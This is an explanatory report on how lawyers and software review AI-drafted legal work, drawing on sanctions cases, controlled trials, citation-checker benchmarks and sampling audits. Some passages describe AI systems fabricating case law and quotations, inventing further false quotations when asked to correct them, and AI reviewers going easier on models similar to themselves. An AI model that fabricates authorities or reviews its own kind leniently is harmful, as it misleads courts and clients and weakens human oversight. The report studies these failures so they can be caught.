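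## Review by a lawyer before anything is filed or signed

A client who hires a lawyer expects that lawyer to catch the software's mistakes. Before filing or signing a draft, the lawyer should confirm that every authority it cites exists and supports the point being made, that nothing material is missing, and that the strategy suits the client. Searching for a citation shows only whether the authority exists. The other checks require reading and research, and judging the strategy also requires knowing what the client wants and can afford.

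Courts mostly ask about citations. According to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*, a federal appeals court that fined two lawyers $15,000 each wrote that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". Reading and verifying every case cited in a draft still wouldn't tell a lawyer whether the draft had missed a defence or whether the client should settle.

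Two American litigators, Jodi Swick and Jarrett Ganer, describe drafts of this kind in Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026). One brief they received cited real cases correctly but relied on a lawyer's declaration that didn't exist and on arguments from a privileged memo. A lawsuit against one of their clients quoted contract terms that weren't in the contract. Swick and Ganer inferred the use of AI from the documents, and their examples come from their own opponents, so the examples can't show how common such filings are.

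### The Illinois brief

In January 2025 a Chicago jury awarded $24 million for brain damage that two children suffered from lead paint in apartments owned by the Chicago Housing Authority. The Authority's lawyers, from the 440-lawyer firm Goldberg Segalla, challenged the verdict in a brief that cited an invented case, *Mack v. Anderson*. The Circuit Court of Cook County's order in *Jordan v. CHA* (2025) describes how the lawyers failed to catch the fake citation.

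Danielle Malaty, a partner, drafted parts of the brief with ChatGPT and didn't check the cases. She knew three other partners would review her work. One of them, Larry Mason, led the team and signed the brief. He gave it what he called "a final look-through" for typos and factual accuracy. He told the judge that nobody expected him to check more than 58 cases. He planned to read them when he prepared for the hearing. According to the firm, colleagues sent finished documents to his assistant, who filed them using a template that already contained his electronic signature.

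*Mack* should have attracted attention. The decision supposedly allowed evidence of other sources of lead, which the judge had excluded and Mason had repeatedly tried to put before the jury. Mason told the judge that he had kept away from that part of the brief because he "kept losing that one". The brief also attributed the decision to the Supreme Court but cited the reports of the Illinois Appellate Court, a mismatch that a careful reader could have noticed without looking anything up.

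The opposing lawyers reported in May that they couldn't find the case. Mason insisted in July that only one citation was wrong, but the opposing lawyers then listed fourteen places where the brief cited cases for points those cases didn't support. In one, the brief claimed a court had reduced an excessive award when it had refused to. Goldberg Segalla blamed AI only for *Mack* and another invented case in an earlier filing, so lawyers may have made some of the other errors themselves. A reviewer who read the cases would have caught errors from either source.

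Mason also said he had no reason to suspect AI because the firm prohibited it. The firm's letter to the court shows that it had required prior approval for AI use until 12 March 2025, then allowed it if lawyers checked the output meticulously. The team filed the brief on 17 March.

ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit* reports that in December the judge ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and Mason $10,000. He did not sanction Malaty, whom the firm had fired. The sanctions were for more than the missed check, because the judge considered the lawyers' conduct after they learned of the errors more serious.

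### Five signatures in Kansas

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in the federal court in Kansas, Overstock wanted to exclude Lexos's technical expert because he had used an incomplete definition of a term in the patents. Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with thirty years' experience, wrote Lexos's response and asked ChatGPT for supporting cases. He also told it to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour, a prompt that called for legal authority to support a conclusion he had already chosen.

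Five lawyers signed the result. Their sworn statements describe what each of them did, and ip fray lists the fines:

| Lawyer | Role | Work on the brief | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Co-counsel | Drafted it with ChatGPT and checked none of the cases it supplied | $5,000 |
| Christopher Joe | Lead counsel | Never read it | $3,000 |
| Kenneth Kula | Senior counsel | Never read it, and was abroad on holiday when it went out | $3,000 |
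| David Cooper | Local counsel, who filed it | Read it on the day it was due but didn't check the citations | $1,000 |
| Michael Doell | Associate | Added exhibit numbers and suggested small corrections | None |

Judge Julie Robinson listed eleven problems in the brief. One was a nonexistent case and another was a wrong reference. The rest were false quotations or false descriptions of real decisions, so a reviewer who checked only whether each case existed would have found at most two of the eleven. One of the misdescribed decisions undermined Lexos's own argument. The brief cited it as allowing experts to rely on a partly wrong definition, but the appeal court in that case had upheld the exclusion of such evidence.

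Cooper had corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier brief, but this time nothing looked wrong to him. Doell's seniors hadn't asked him to question the work of a lawyer with decades more experience. Joe and Kula pointed out that their firm banned AI, but Seth worked at a different firm. Robinson ordered Joe to introduce procedures for checking authorities, because a ban without training or enforcement would not prevent a repeat.

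Adding reviewers helps only if each one checks the work. If four lawyers each independently caught half of all errors, about 6% would get past all four. In Kansas, five lawyers signed but none verified the cited cases, so no errors were caught until the opponent checked.

### Which lawyers get caught

Goldberg Segalla is larger than most firms whose filings have contained known or suspected AI errors. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, up to October 2025, in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, 50% were lawyers working alone and 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. Only 34 of the cases identified the software. ChatGPT appeared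 in 18 of these, and Westlaw's AI tools, which are made for lawyers, appeared in six.

Pfefferkorn's analysis doesn't establish that small firms check less. She notes that small practices dominate the American profession, and she doesn't compare their share of these cases with their share of all filings. Small firms may well have less time, fewer second readers and poorer access to paid databases, but large firms may also have staff who remove invented cases before anyone else sees them. Because courts mostly notice fabricated material, the analysis is better evidence of who skips the easiest check than of who misses a defence or picks a bad strategy.

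### Signing without reading, and reading without noticing

People were signing legal documents without reading them long before AI. Before American banks could take a home through the courts, an employee often had to swear that the details of the debt were correct. In 2010 it emerged that employees had been signing these statements in bulk without checking them, a practice that became known as robo-signing. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute over a full working month. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion over this and other abuses.

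Many of the borrowers had missed payments, so signing a statement without reading it often did no visible harm, and the practice could continue. But a judge could no longer tell from the signature whether anybody had looked at the file.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, affects people who, unlike the robo-signers, believe they are reading what they sign. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students did a simulated flying task with or without a computer aid. Those with the aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than those without it, and they often followed its wrong instructions even though their other instruments contradicted it.

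*The Promise and the Peril of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Legg, McNamara and Alimardani, 2025) applies the idea to lawyers, along with "verification drift", in which people check less as they come to trust the software. The volume of work makes both worse. eDiscovery Today's *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough to Ensure Success* (2026) quotes Jerry Lawson's description of a reviewer who is late for lunch and is on output 37 of 40. LexBlog (2026) adds that AI produces work much faster than people can evaluate it, so organisations are tempted to cut the review that causes the delay.

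### Trials of AI-assisted legal work

Lawyers may still benefit from using AI. In the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis, 60 law students did four tasks each, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

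Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), which gave students six tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. The students worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources it retrieves. LawSites (2025) reported 127 participants in the version first circulated that year, while Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives 137 for the published version. Clio now sells Vincent, but neither company whose tool was tested helped fund the trial.

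Both tools, o1-preview and Vincent, improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50 to 130% on five of the six tasks. If productivity means work per hour, a 50% gain cuts the time for a task by a third, and a 130% gain cuts it by more than half. o1-preview also made the analysis deeper, and Vincent didn't increase the number of hallucinations.

A 2026 follow-up trial comes closer to testing how people judge AI output. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that about 100 students took part. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the design. The students had up to 75 minutes to combine five sources into a statement of an unfamiliar legal rule, and half used Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the students then took a short closed-book test and wrote a client memo, both without AI. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the memo with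 Gemini.

The students who started with AI did 50 to 70% better on the first task. They also wrote better memos afterwards without it, so using it hadn't stopped them from learning the rule. In the final stage, weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or short of time.

The strong memos could have declined because of automation bias, with students accepting changes they should have rejected. But every student used Gemini at this stage, so there was no group that revised without it for comparison. Some of the highest-scoring memos had probably scored well partly by luck and would have scored lower the second time anyway, just as some of the lowest would have scored higher. The 20-minute limit may also have contributed to the decline.

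These trials measured the quality of students' finished work, not how many planted mistakes a practising lawyer would find in a draft. A firm would need that count before relying on review.

### What checking costs

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that checking AI's work can use up the time it saves. Lawyers must not mislead the court, so the more work they give to software that may be wrong, the more they have to verify by hand, and the net value is often negligible. A Future Ready Lawyer podcast episode with Yuvaraj, also titled *The Verification-Value Paradox*, describes this net value as the time saved minus the time spent verifying.

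*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes another cost, the time needed to redo the work when a check finds an error. If a lawyer gives a whole task to AI, the expected cost is:

Cost = using the AI + checking + (chance of an error × chance of catching it × cost of doing the task by hand)

Suppose a brief with 20 cited cases takes a lawyer 300 minutes to research and write without AI, including reading the papers and consulting the client. Suppose also that the AI makes a serious error in one draft in eight, and that a full review catches four in five of these errors. The lawyer then rewrites one brief in ten, which adds an average of 30 minutes per brief.

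| Step | Minutes | Running total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct the AI and read the draft | 30 | 30 | 270 |
| Confirm that the 20 cases exist | 20 | 50 | 250 |
| Read the relevant part of each case | 120 | 170 | 130 |
| Read the client's papers and research the main issues, to find omissions | 90 | 260 | 40 |
| Discuss the strategy with the client | 20 | 280 | 20 |
| Rewrite one brief in ten | 30 | 310 | −10 |

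These times are invented, but they illustrate why lawyers tend to cut their review short. A lawyer saves more than four hours if she stops after confirming that the cases exist, but loses ten minutes if she does the whole review. The client may not be able to tell which brief was fully reviewed.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers nevertheless keep checking because sanctions, negligence claims and damage to their reputation would cost them more than the checks do. Whether that is true depends on the chance of getting caught. The steps after the existence check take 260 minutes in this example, or $1,300 at $300 an hour. A $10,000 fine alone would justify that expense only if skipping the steps carried at least a 13% chance of being fined. Opponents report invented cases but not overlooked defences, so the penalties are strongest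 for skipping the existence check, which is the cheapest step.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) points out that Yuvaraj's argument rests on no new empirical evidence and that practitioners can choose to use AI only where it helps. For example, a payment reminder might take fifteen minutes to write by hand, while an AI draft might take only three to check. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) likewise distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which are quick to verify, from core legal work, which isn't.

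The table also makes AI look worse than it is. A lawyer who finds an error can usually repair part of the draft instead of starting again. A careful firm would also have a second lawyer check a brief written without AI, so not all of the checking is extra work created by AI. However, the productivity gains in the students' trials could be overstated if the students checked less than a court would expect of a lawyer.

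### Whether a human check still helps

Young told Thomas that the human in the loop might soon be more of a risk than a benefit, and that lawyers rarely need to change Garfield's output. The lack of changes could mean that the output is nearly always right, or that the lawyers have stopped noticing its errors.

Human review can certainly make good work worse, since a tired lawyer may "correct" a date that was right. Let p be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects, and i the share of correct drafts that she spoils. Review reduces the number of wrong drafts only if:

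p × c > (1 − p) × i

Suppose Garfield produces 10,000 letters and 1% are wrong. If a lawyer corrects 60% of the wrong letters and introduces errors into 0.2% of the correct ones, she removes 60 errors and adds about 20. If the software improves until only 0.2% of letters are wrong, she removes 12 errors and still adds about 20. With these figures, her review adds more errors than it removes when fewer than about one letter in 300 is wrong. Young's prediction is therefore plausible for routine letters, especially because reviewers who rarely see an error tend to pay less attention.

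To test the lawyer's check, Garfield could save each letter as it stood before and after the check, and have outside experts mark a random sample without telling them which version they had. The experts would count the errors that the lawyer removed and those she added, and record how much harm each would have done, since one wrong deadline can do more harm than fifty misspelt names. The 99% accuracy that Young claims for Garfield's checking program doesn't show that the program catches errors, because if 1% of letters are wrong, a program that approved every letter would also be right 99% of the time.

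The result for letters wouldn't apply to all of Garfield's work. The notes to an episode of Garfield's podcast, *Litigating AI*, claim that hallucinations are falling below the level of human error, but only on "bounded tasks". Choosing between a £1,400 offer and a trial isn't bounded in the way that a payment reminder is. In *Garfield.law & the ‘Robot Solicitor’ Sensation*, the law firm Teacher Stern describes the product as mostly filling in forms, and thinks the written arguments it generates for hearings need human review.

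Legal scholars have also criticised the habit of adding a human to make a system safe. Crootof and Kaminski (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call it the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that a machine lacks some ability and add a person who has it, without asking whether that person will have the time, information and authority to use it. Tschider argues in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology* that a human reviewer can't overcome poor design and may end up taking the blame for it. Both arguments apply to the Kansas associate, whose seniors gave him a brief to edit but no authority to question it.

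If no person assesses a case, however, perhaps nobody will ask about facts that aren't in the papers. The plumber's customer might have just lost his job and be unable to pay a judgment. He might also be a neighbour who sends the plumber half his work. A lawyer can learn this in a five-minute call and suggest instalments. She can also explain why she advised against suing, and the plumber can argue with her. An AI agent can produce an explanation too, but nobody will have weighed the alternatives and taken responsibility for the choice.

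A lawyer who only signs provides none of this, so dropping her signature would remove little except false reassurance. The SRA holds named solicitors accountable for all of Garfield's output, whether or not they read it.

### Better ways to review

A firm can start by matching the depth of review to the stakes of a step and how hard it is to undo. It could check a sample of payment reminders but fully review any admission, settlement or disclosure of documents. The rule should also cover decisions not to act, because a firm that reviews only outgoing documents would have missed the agent's decision to leave out the £1,600 boiler claim.

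Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues tested a related idea in an e-discovery simulation, but they set the amount of attorney review by the agent's uncertainty, not by how serious a mistake would be.

The lawyer can also write down her own position before she reads the draft. For the boiler claim, she would spend ten minutes with the original papers and note whom to sue, for how much, by what date and what offer to accept. She has to use the original papers because the agent's summary might contain the same wrong date as the draft. If the draft then describes the claim as out of time, she has to resolve the contradiction with her notes before approving it. None of the students' trials tested this method. The last stage of the 2026 trial gives some reason for caution, since students who had already written a strong memo sometimes let the software make it worse.

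The Illinois and Kansas cases suggest naming one person for each decision. The file would record who read the cited cases, who looked for omissions and who chose the strategy, and each person would have the power to stop the filing. They also need time, which Cooper didn't have because he received the Kansas drafts on the day they were due. After that case, his firm began drafting a rule that local counsel must check every citation independently. The rule addresses the lack of checking that let the errors through, but no trial has shown how much review improves when one named person is responsible instead of several people sharing responsibility.

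The most direct way for a firm to test whether review works is to plant known mistakes in some drafts and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security services have long done something similar with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, but the method has no record in the review of legal strategy.

Suppose a firm plants 20 errors in drafts over three months and the reviewer catches 12, or 60%. If she also finds 30 genuine errors in the same drafts, there were probably about 50, and she missed about 20. This estimate is rough, because with only 20 planted errors her true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 36% to 81%. It also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the genuine ones. If the firm plants only citations to invented cases, the test will overstate her catch rate, so the firm should also delete a defence from some drafts or change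 a date so that it contradicts the papers. Someone has to keep a list of every planted error and remove those the reviewer misses, or the test will put false statements before a court.

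## Software checks and audits across a caseload

A firm with 10,000 cases can't afford to have a lawyer read every draft closely, but software can run the same checks on all of them cheaply. But each check finds only certain kinds of error, so a draft can pass every check and still be wrong.

### Checks on a single document

The simplest checks compare a draft with something outside it and need little or no legal judgment:

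| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Citation lookup | A case that doesn't exist, or a name that doesn't match its reference | A real case that doesn't support the point |
| Quotation matching | Words that aren't in the cited judgment | An accurate quotation that misleads out of context |
| Date and number reconciliation | A sum or date that appears nowhere in the client's papers | A genuine date used for the wrong purpose, or a sum the draft leaves out |
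| Coverage of sources | A file the agent never opened, or a missing standard section | A fact the agent read and then left out |

The agent that wrongly dropped the plumber's £1,600 boiler claim would pass all four checks. The statute it relies on is real and sets a six-year limit. October 2020 appears in the papers because that is when he fitted the boiler. The agent opened every file, including the written agreement that moved the payment date to March 2021. Its draft claim covers only the £400 repair, so it contains nothing about the boiler to check.

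A program could also run the comparison the other way and list every date and sum in the papers that the draft doesn't use. That list would include the £1,600 and 31 March 2021. A lawyer could read it in a minute if the papers were an invoice and a few text messages, but for the purchase of a company it might have hundreds of entries, nearly all of which the agent would have been right to leave out.

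Even citation lookup misses errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested citation checkers on 1,300 short texts containing 4,499 citations, about a quarter of them wrong. Most of the texts were excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers had inserted errors into half of these. The best checker, a GPT-5 agent that could search a legal database, found 84.4% of the errors. It was good at spotting nonexistent cases and mismatched names.

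But the agent raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, was only 55.0%. If both figures count the same citations, only about 41% of its flags were right. That share would be lower in an ordinary brief, where far fewer than a quarter of the citations are wrong. Some flags counted as false alarms may have been mistakes in the original briefs, since the agent also found real errors in filings that predate language models.

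Part of the problem is limited access to the law. Commercial databases are expensive, and Liu and colleagues attribute some failures to a lack of free data on citations and page numbers. Their agent found only 52.8% of the wrong page references. A self-represented litigant with a free checker would have the same difficulty.

It is harder to check whether a real case supports the point it is cited for. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered some of the citations in court opinions and legal briefs, then gave models each passage with the text of the cited page. The models noticed 93 to 100% of the altered citations that led to an unrelated case. When the citation led to a different page of the right case, they noticed only 37 to 61% in court opinions and 52 to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept the wrong page because it discussed the right subject.

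A wrong page number is a minor error, but it is a useful stand-in for a more serious one, which is citing a case that is on topic but doesn't say what the brief claims. The models that caught more wrong page numbers often raised more false alarms. On the court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong pages and wrongly flagged 4.1% of the good citations, while GPT-4o caught 60.6% and wrongly flagged 34.9%. In a brief with 20 good citations, that is about one false alarm from Claude and seven from GPT-4o. When Verma explicitly told the models to verify the cited page, they caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

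Quotation matching is more dependable, because ordinary software can compare the words one by one if it has the full judgment. The software would still approve a quotation in which the judge was only summarising the losing side's argument.

### Release gates in Parthenon

A release gate is a check that a document must pass before anyone can file, send or sign it. Parthenon, the framework that Geng and Liu tested on Harvey's benchmark, makes the agent audit its own draft before finishing. The agent must trace every figure, then every date, to the client's papers. Next it compares the draft with a list of the sections that kind of document needs, and checks the citations. Finally, it looks for gaps in the reasoning.

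The table shows how four models did with and without Parthenon on the benchmark's 1,251 matters:

| Model | Criteria met without Parthenon | Criteria met with Parthenon | Matters completed without | Matters completed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.2% | 82.0% | 14 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 89.9% | 47 | 137 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.6% | 77.8% | 14 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 90.2% | 148 | 150 |

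The gain was 7.4 to 13.8 percentage points for three of the models and 6.2 points for Haiku. But even the best combination left 1,101 matters incomplete.

Sonnet completed only two more matters, although its share of failed criteria fell from 17.2% to 9.8%. At that rate, a matter with 57 criteria still contains between five and six mistakes on average. Parthenon improved most of Sonnet's drafts but did not make them complete, so a lawyer would still have to check them for errors, though there would be fewer to find.

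The kinds of error that fell most are also the easiest for a program to detect. For GPT-5.5, errors in the document's form, such as a missing section, fell by about two thirds. Errors in numbers and dates fell by about half, and missing facts by just over 40%.

These gains come from the whole framework, including its catalogues and written procedures, and Geng and Liu didn't test the gates separately. Parthenon has 1,251 procedures, one for each task in the benchmark. An automatic review removed task-specific details from them, but a firm with a new kind of matter would have no tailored procedure for it, so the gain in practice could be smaller.

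### When one model checks another

A second language model can assess whether £350 is a sensible settlement, which fixed rules can't do. Its assessment may be wrong, but it costs far less than a lawyer's.

The easiest way to check a draft is to have the model that wrote it review it. In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a Louisiana case of May 2026, a plaintiff's lawyer named Wilkins had Claude write a brief, and a law clerk who read it found invented quotations. According to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), Wilkins told Claude about the errors, asked it to correct them, and filed the result without reviewing it.

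The new version also contained false quotations. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the judge found seven quotations that either didn't appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. He fined Wilkins $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. Wilkins has promised that "a human with a law degree" will check every citation and quotation before he files anything.

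The clerk's review had worked, but it covered only the first draft. A model that can't open the cited judgments can't look up the correct wording, so when asked for a correction it may invent something new. A firm should therefore treat each correction as a new draft and run every check again.

Models can also overlook their own mistakes even when they have the knowledge to correct them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often left an error in their own output uncorrected but fixed the same error when it appeared to come from someone else. The rate of this blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models. None was a reasoning model, so current agents may do better. Adding "Wait" after the mistake often made a model correct itself.

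One possible remedy is to review the draft in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) presented this as an improvement over review in the same session. Later that year, its author reanalysed the data without one batch of records of uncertain origin, and the advantage shrank to 1.5 points on the F1 scale. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) acknowledges that this difference could easily be chance.

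Song also tested models from other companies as reviewers. Claude had written 30 pieces of software work, such as code and tutorials, containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from Google did no better than Claude. The test didn't include legal documents.

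The share of drafts still wrong after review is the error rate multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate. If 10% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer misses 20% of those, 2% remain wrong, or 200 in every 10,000. If the reviewer shares the drafting model's blind spots and misses 60%, 600 remain wrong. A firm that tested its reviewer on another model's mistakes might measure the 20% miss rate and expect 200 wrong drafts instead of 600.

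### Whether AI reviewers favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether models are more lenient towards models that resemble them. They first needed a measure of similarity. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree by chance on 82% of questions, because both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 91%, their similarity is:

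(0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The researchers refined this standard measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by factoring in each model's confidence.

Nine models then marked other models' answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama had scored 51%.

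In a 2025 study of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more accurate models also made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, though Jo and colleagues later found that it could explain most of the similarity in their own data. The 2025 study tested models that are now old and measured similarity on multiple-choice tests, so the size of the effect may not apply to legal agents. The trend still matters because a firm depends most on an AI reviewer when the remaining errors are too subtle for its lawyers to notice.

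More encouraging evidence comes from Legal Research Bench, which uses GPT-5.4 to mark answers. Drozdov and colleagues first had GPT-5.4 and three attorneys mark the same 341 criteria, drawn from 45 answers to 15 questions. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87.4% of the criteria, while the attorneys agreed with one another on 83.4%. The majority failed 32.3% of the criteria, and GPT-5.4 wrongly passed about 17% of those (5.6% of all criteria). It wrongly failed about 10% of the criteria that the majority had passed (7.0% of all criteria). The study compared three models as possible graders and found no sign that any was lenient towards its own company's models.

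But this grader only had to look for points that lawyers had already listed for each answer. A reviewer of real work, such as the plumber's case, has no such list. A model that reviews his draft has to work out for itself that the boiler claim is missing, and it may overlook the claim for the same reason the drafting model did. As with a lawyer's review, it would help to have the model list the possible claims before it sees the draft.

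False alarms also take up lawyers' time. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 drafts are wrong, and the reviewer catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. A lawyer then has to look at 1,700 drafts, of which 900 are fine. After a few weeks, she may start to dismiss the flags without reading the drafts.

### Estimating the error rate from a sample

None of these checks measures how many errors get through. To find out, a firm can run a sampling audit, in which experts review a random sample of finished cases to estimate the error rate across all finished cases. The experts should work from the client's papers and the law, not from the software's rules.

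Suppose the debt-recovery service has 10,000 cases, and its experts review 300 and find no errors. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make the result less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject solves:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

If experts review 300 cases and find no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is almost exactly 1%, or about 100 wrong cases in 10,000. More generally, the rule of three puts the bound after n cases without an error at about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the experts would have to review 3,000 cases without finding an error.

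The upper bound on the error rate is higher if the experts find errors. If they find three in 300 cases, the estimated rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%. The bound must also allow for errors the experts miss. If they miss one in five, a sample of 300 with no errors found gives a bound of 1.25%.

Garfield's founder plans to sample cases by risk, which should uncover more errors per hour of work than random sampling. But a firm that wants to know the error rate across its whole caseload also needs to check some randomly chosen cases.

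### Shared faults and rare faults

The rule of three treats each case as separate evidence, which overstates what a firm learns from cases that share a template. Suppose the 300 cases consist of 30 from each of ten templates, and errors in cases from the same template have a correlation of 0.2. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent cases that would be equally informative, is:

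300 ÷ [1 + (30 − 1) × 0.2] ≈ 44

The upper bound is then 3 ÷ 44, or nearly 7%, so even if the audit finds no errors, there could be almost 700 wrong cases instead of 100.

Reviewing more cases from each template hardly helps. Even with 300 from each, or 3,000 in all, the effective sample is only about 49. Experts would use their time better by reading the ten templates closely.

Correlations this large do occur in tests of legal AI. Thirteen models answered every question in Legal Research Bench, and Drozdov and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.40 between the models' results on the same question. The 5,369 answers are therefore about as informative as 926 independent ones. A firm would still have to measure the correlation between its own agent's cases, because the 0.40 figure is for different models answering the same question.

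A random sample is also likely to miss a rare fault. Suppose the wrong starting date affects one case in 1,000, or ten of the service's 10,000 clients. The chance that a sample of 300 contains none of them is about 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%.

The service can improve its chances by stratifying the sample, that is, dividing the cases into groups and sampling each group separately. Suppose 200 of the clients had given a customer extra time to pay, and the ten wrong cases are among them. If the experts take 60 of their 300 cases from this group, they will miss all ten less than 3% of the time. When they estimate the overall error rate, they must weight each group by its true size, or the 60 cases will count for too much.

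Sampling groups of cases separately works only if the firm thinks of the right groups and can find the cases that belong in them. A search of the agent's notes for extended payment dates would miss the clients the audit needs to find, whose agreements the agent had ignored. A search of the original messages for phrases such as "pay you in March" would be safer. Other groups worth sampling include rejected claims, settlements and cases handled just after an update.

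### The precedent in document review

Courts already accept sampling of this kind in e-discovery. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some of a party's documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from the labels and sorts the rest. Judge Andrew Peck approved the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a New York case with about three million emails. Under the protocol, lawyers were to check a random sample of 2,399 documents the software had rejected. An English court approved technology-assisted review in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016).

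The lawyers can estimate recall, the share of relevant documents that the software found, by checking a sample of the documents it rejected. Suppose the software selects 100,000 documents out of a million, and 80,000 of those are relevant. The lawyers check 2,400 of the 900,000 rejected documents and find 24 relevant ones, or 1%. That suggests the software missed about 9,000 relevant documents, so it found 80,000 out of 89,000, or about 90%. The two sides can then argue about whether 90% is enough.

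Legal strategy is harder to validate than document review. A lawyer can often decide in a minute whether a document is relevant, but judging whether a claim was worth bringing takes much longer, and two good lawyers may disagree. The opposing party also has a reason to demand a thorough document search, but it has no reason to object when an agent drops a claim against it.

Still, a firm could copy the idea of checking what the software rejected. The debt-recovery service, for example, could sample the claims that its agent advised clients not to bring.

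### Re-testing after updates and comparing groups

There is no similar court-approved standard for auditing automated strategy, and the remaining methods are mostly proposals or experiments.

An audit covers the system that handled the sampled cases, so its results can become outdated when the model changes. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions of ChatGPT and counted citations to cases that didn't exist or had a different name. The rate of these errors was about 25% for the earlier versions, fell to 1.23% in mid-2024, and rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. A firm that had tested the best 2024 version and then switched to GPT-5.1 without re-testing could have had five times as many bad citations as it expected.

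To catch errors introduced by updates, a firm can keep a fixed set of past cases with known answers and run every new version of its legal software on them before using it for clients. Software developers call this regression testing. If an update raised the error rate from 0.5% to 10.5%, a set of 300 cases would make the problem obvious, because the expected number of errors would rise from one or two to about 31. A smaller change is harder to detect. An increase from 1% to 2% would raise the expected number from three to six, but six or more errors would also occur about 8% of the time if the rate were still 1%.

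Parthenon tests its own revisions in a similar way. It adopts a change to its tools or procedures only if the new version scores higher than the best one so far, and otherwise restores the old version. But in a trial on ten hard tasks, Geng and Liu found that scores varied by several points from one version to the next, so some of the adopted changes may have scored higher by chance.

An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of clients. Suppose 9,000 of the service's clients write in English and 1,000 in Polish, and the agent makes errors in 1% of the English cases and 4% of the Polish ones. The overall rate is 1.3%. A random sample of 300 would include about 30 Polish cases, with a 29% chance that none of them would contain an error. If the experts review 150 cases from each group instead, they can expect to find one or two errors in the English cases and about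 six in the Polish ones.

The service could also count how often the agent tells each language group to drop a claim. This takes no expert review and covers all 10,000 cases. A difference would give the service a reason to submit the same claim in both languages and compare the advice. The difference alone wouldn't prove that the agent treats Polish speakers worse, because they may bring different kinds of claim.

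### Tracing and correcting affected cases

When someone finds a fault, the firm has to identify every case it affected. To do that, it needs a log of each decision that records the model version, the instructions, the template and the rules in force at the time. The log should also show which documents the agent read and what a reviewer changed.

Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues include such a log in their design for privilege review, which would also send uncertain documents to an attorney. The system would store each step with a code computed from its contents, so that an attorney could trace a decision to the passage and reasoning behind it. They report no test of the log.

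Even the model version can be hard to determine. Song's records list the models the experiment requested, but not the versions the providers' servers ran. A law firm that uses a model over the internet could have the same gap in its log unless the provider confirms the version for every request.

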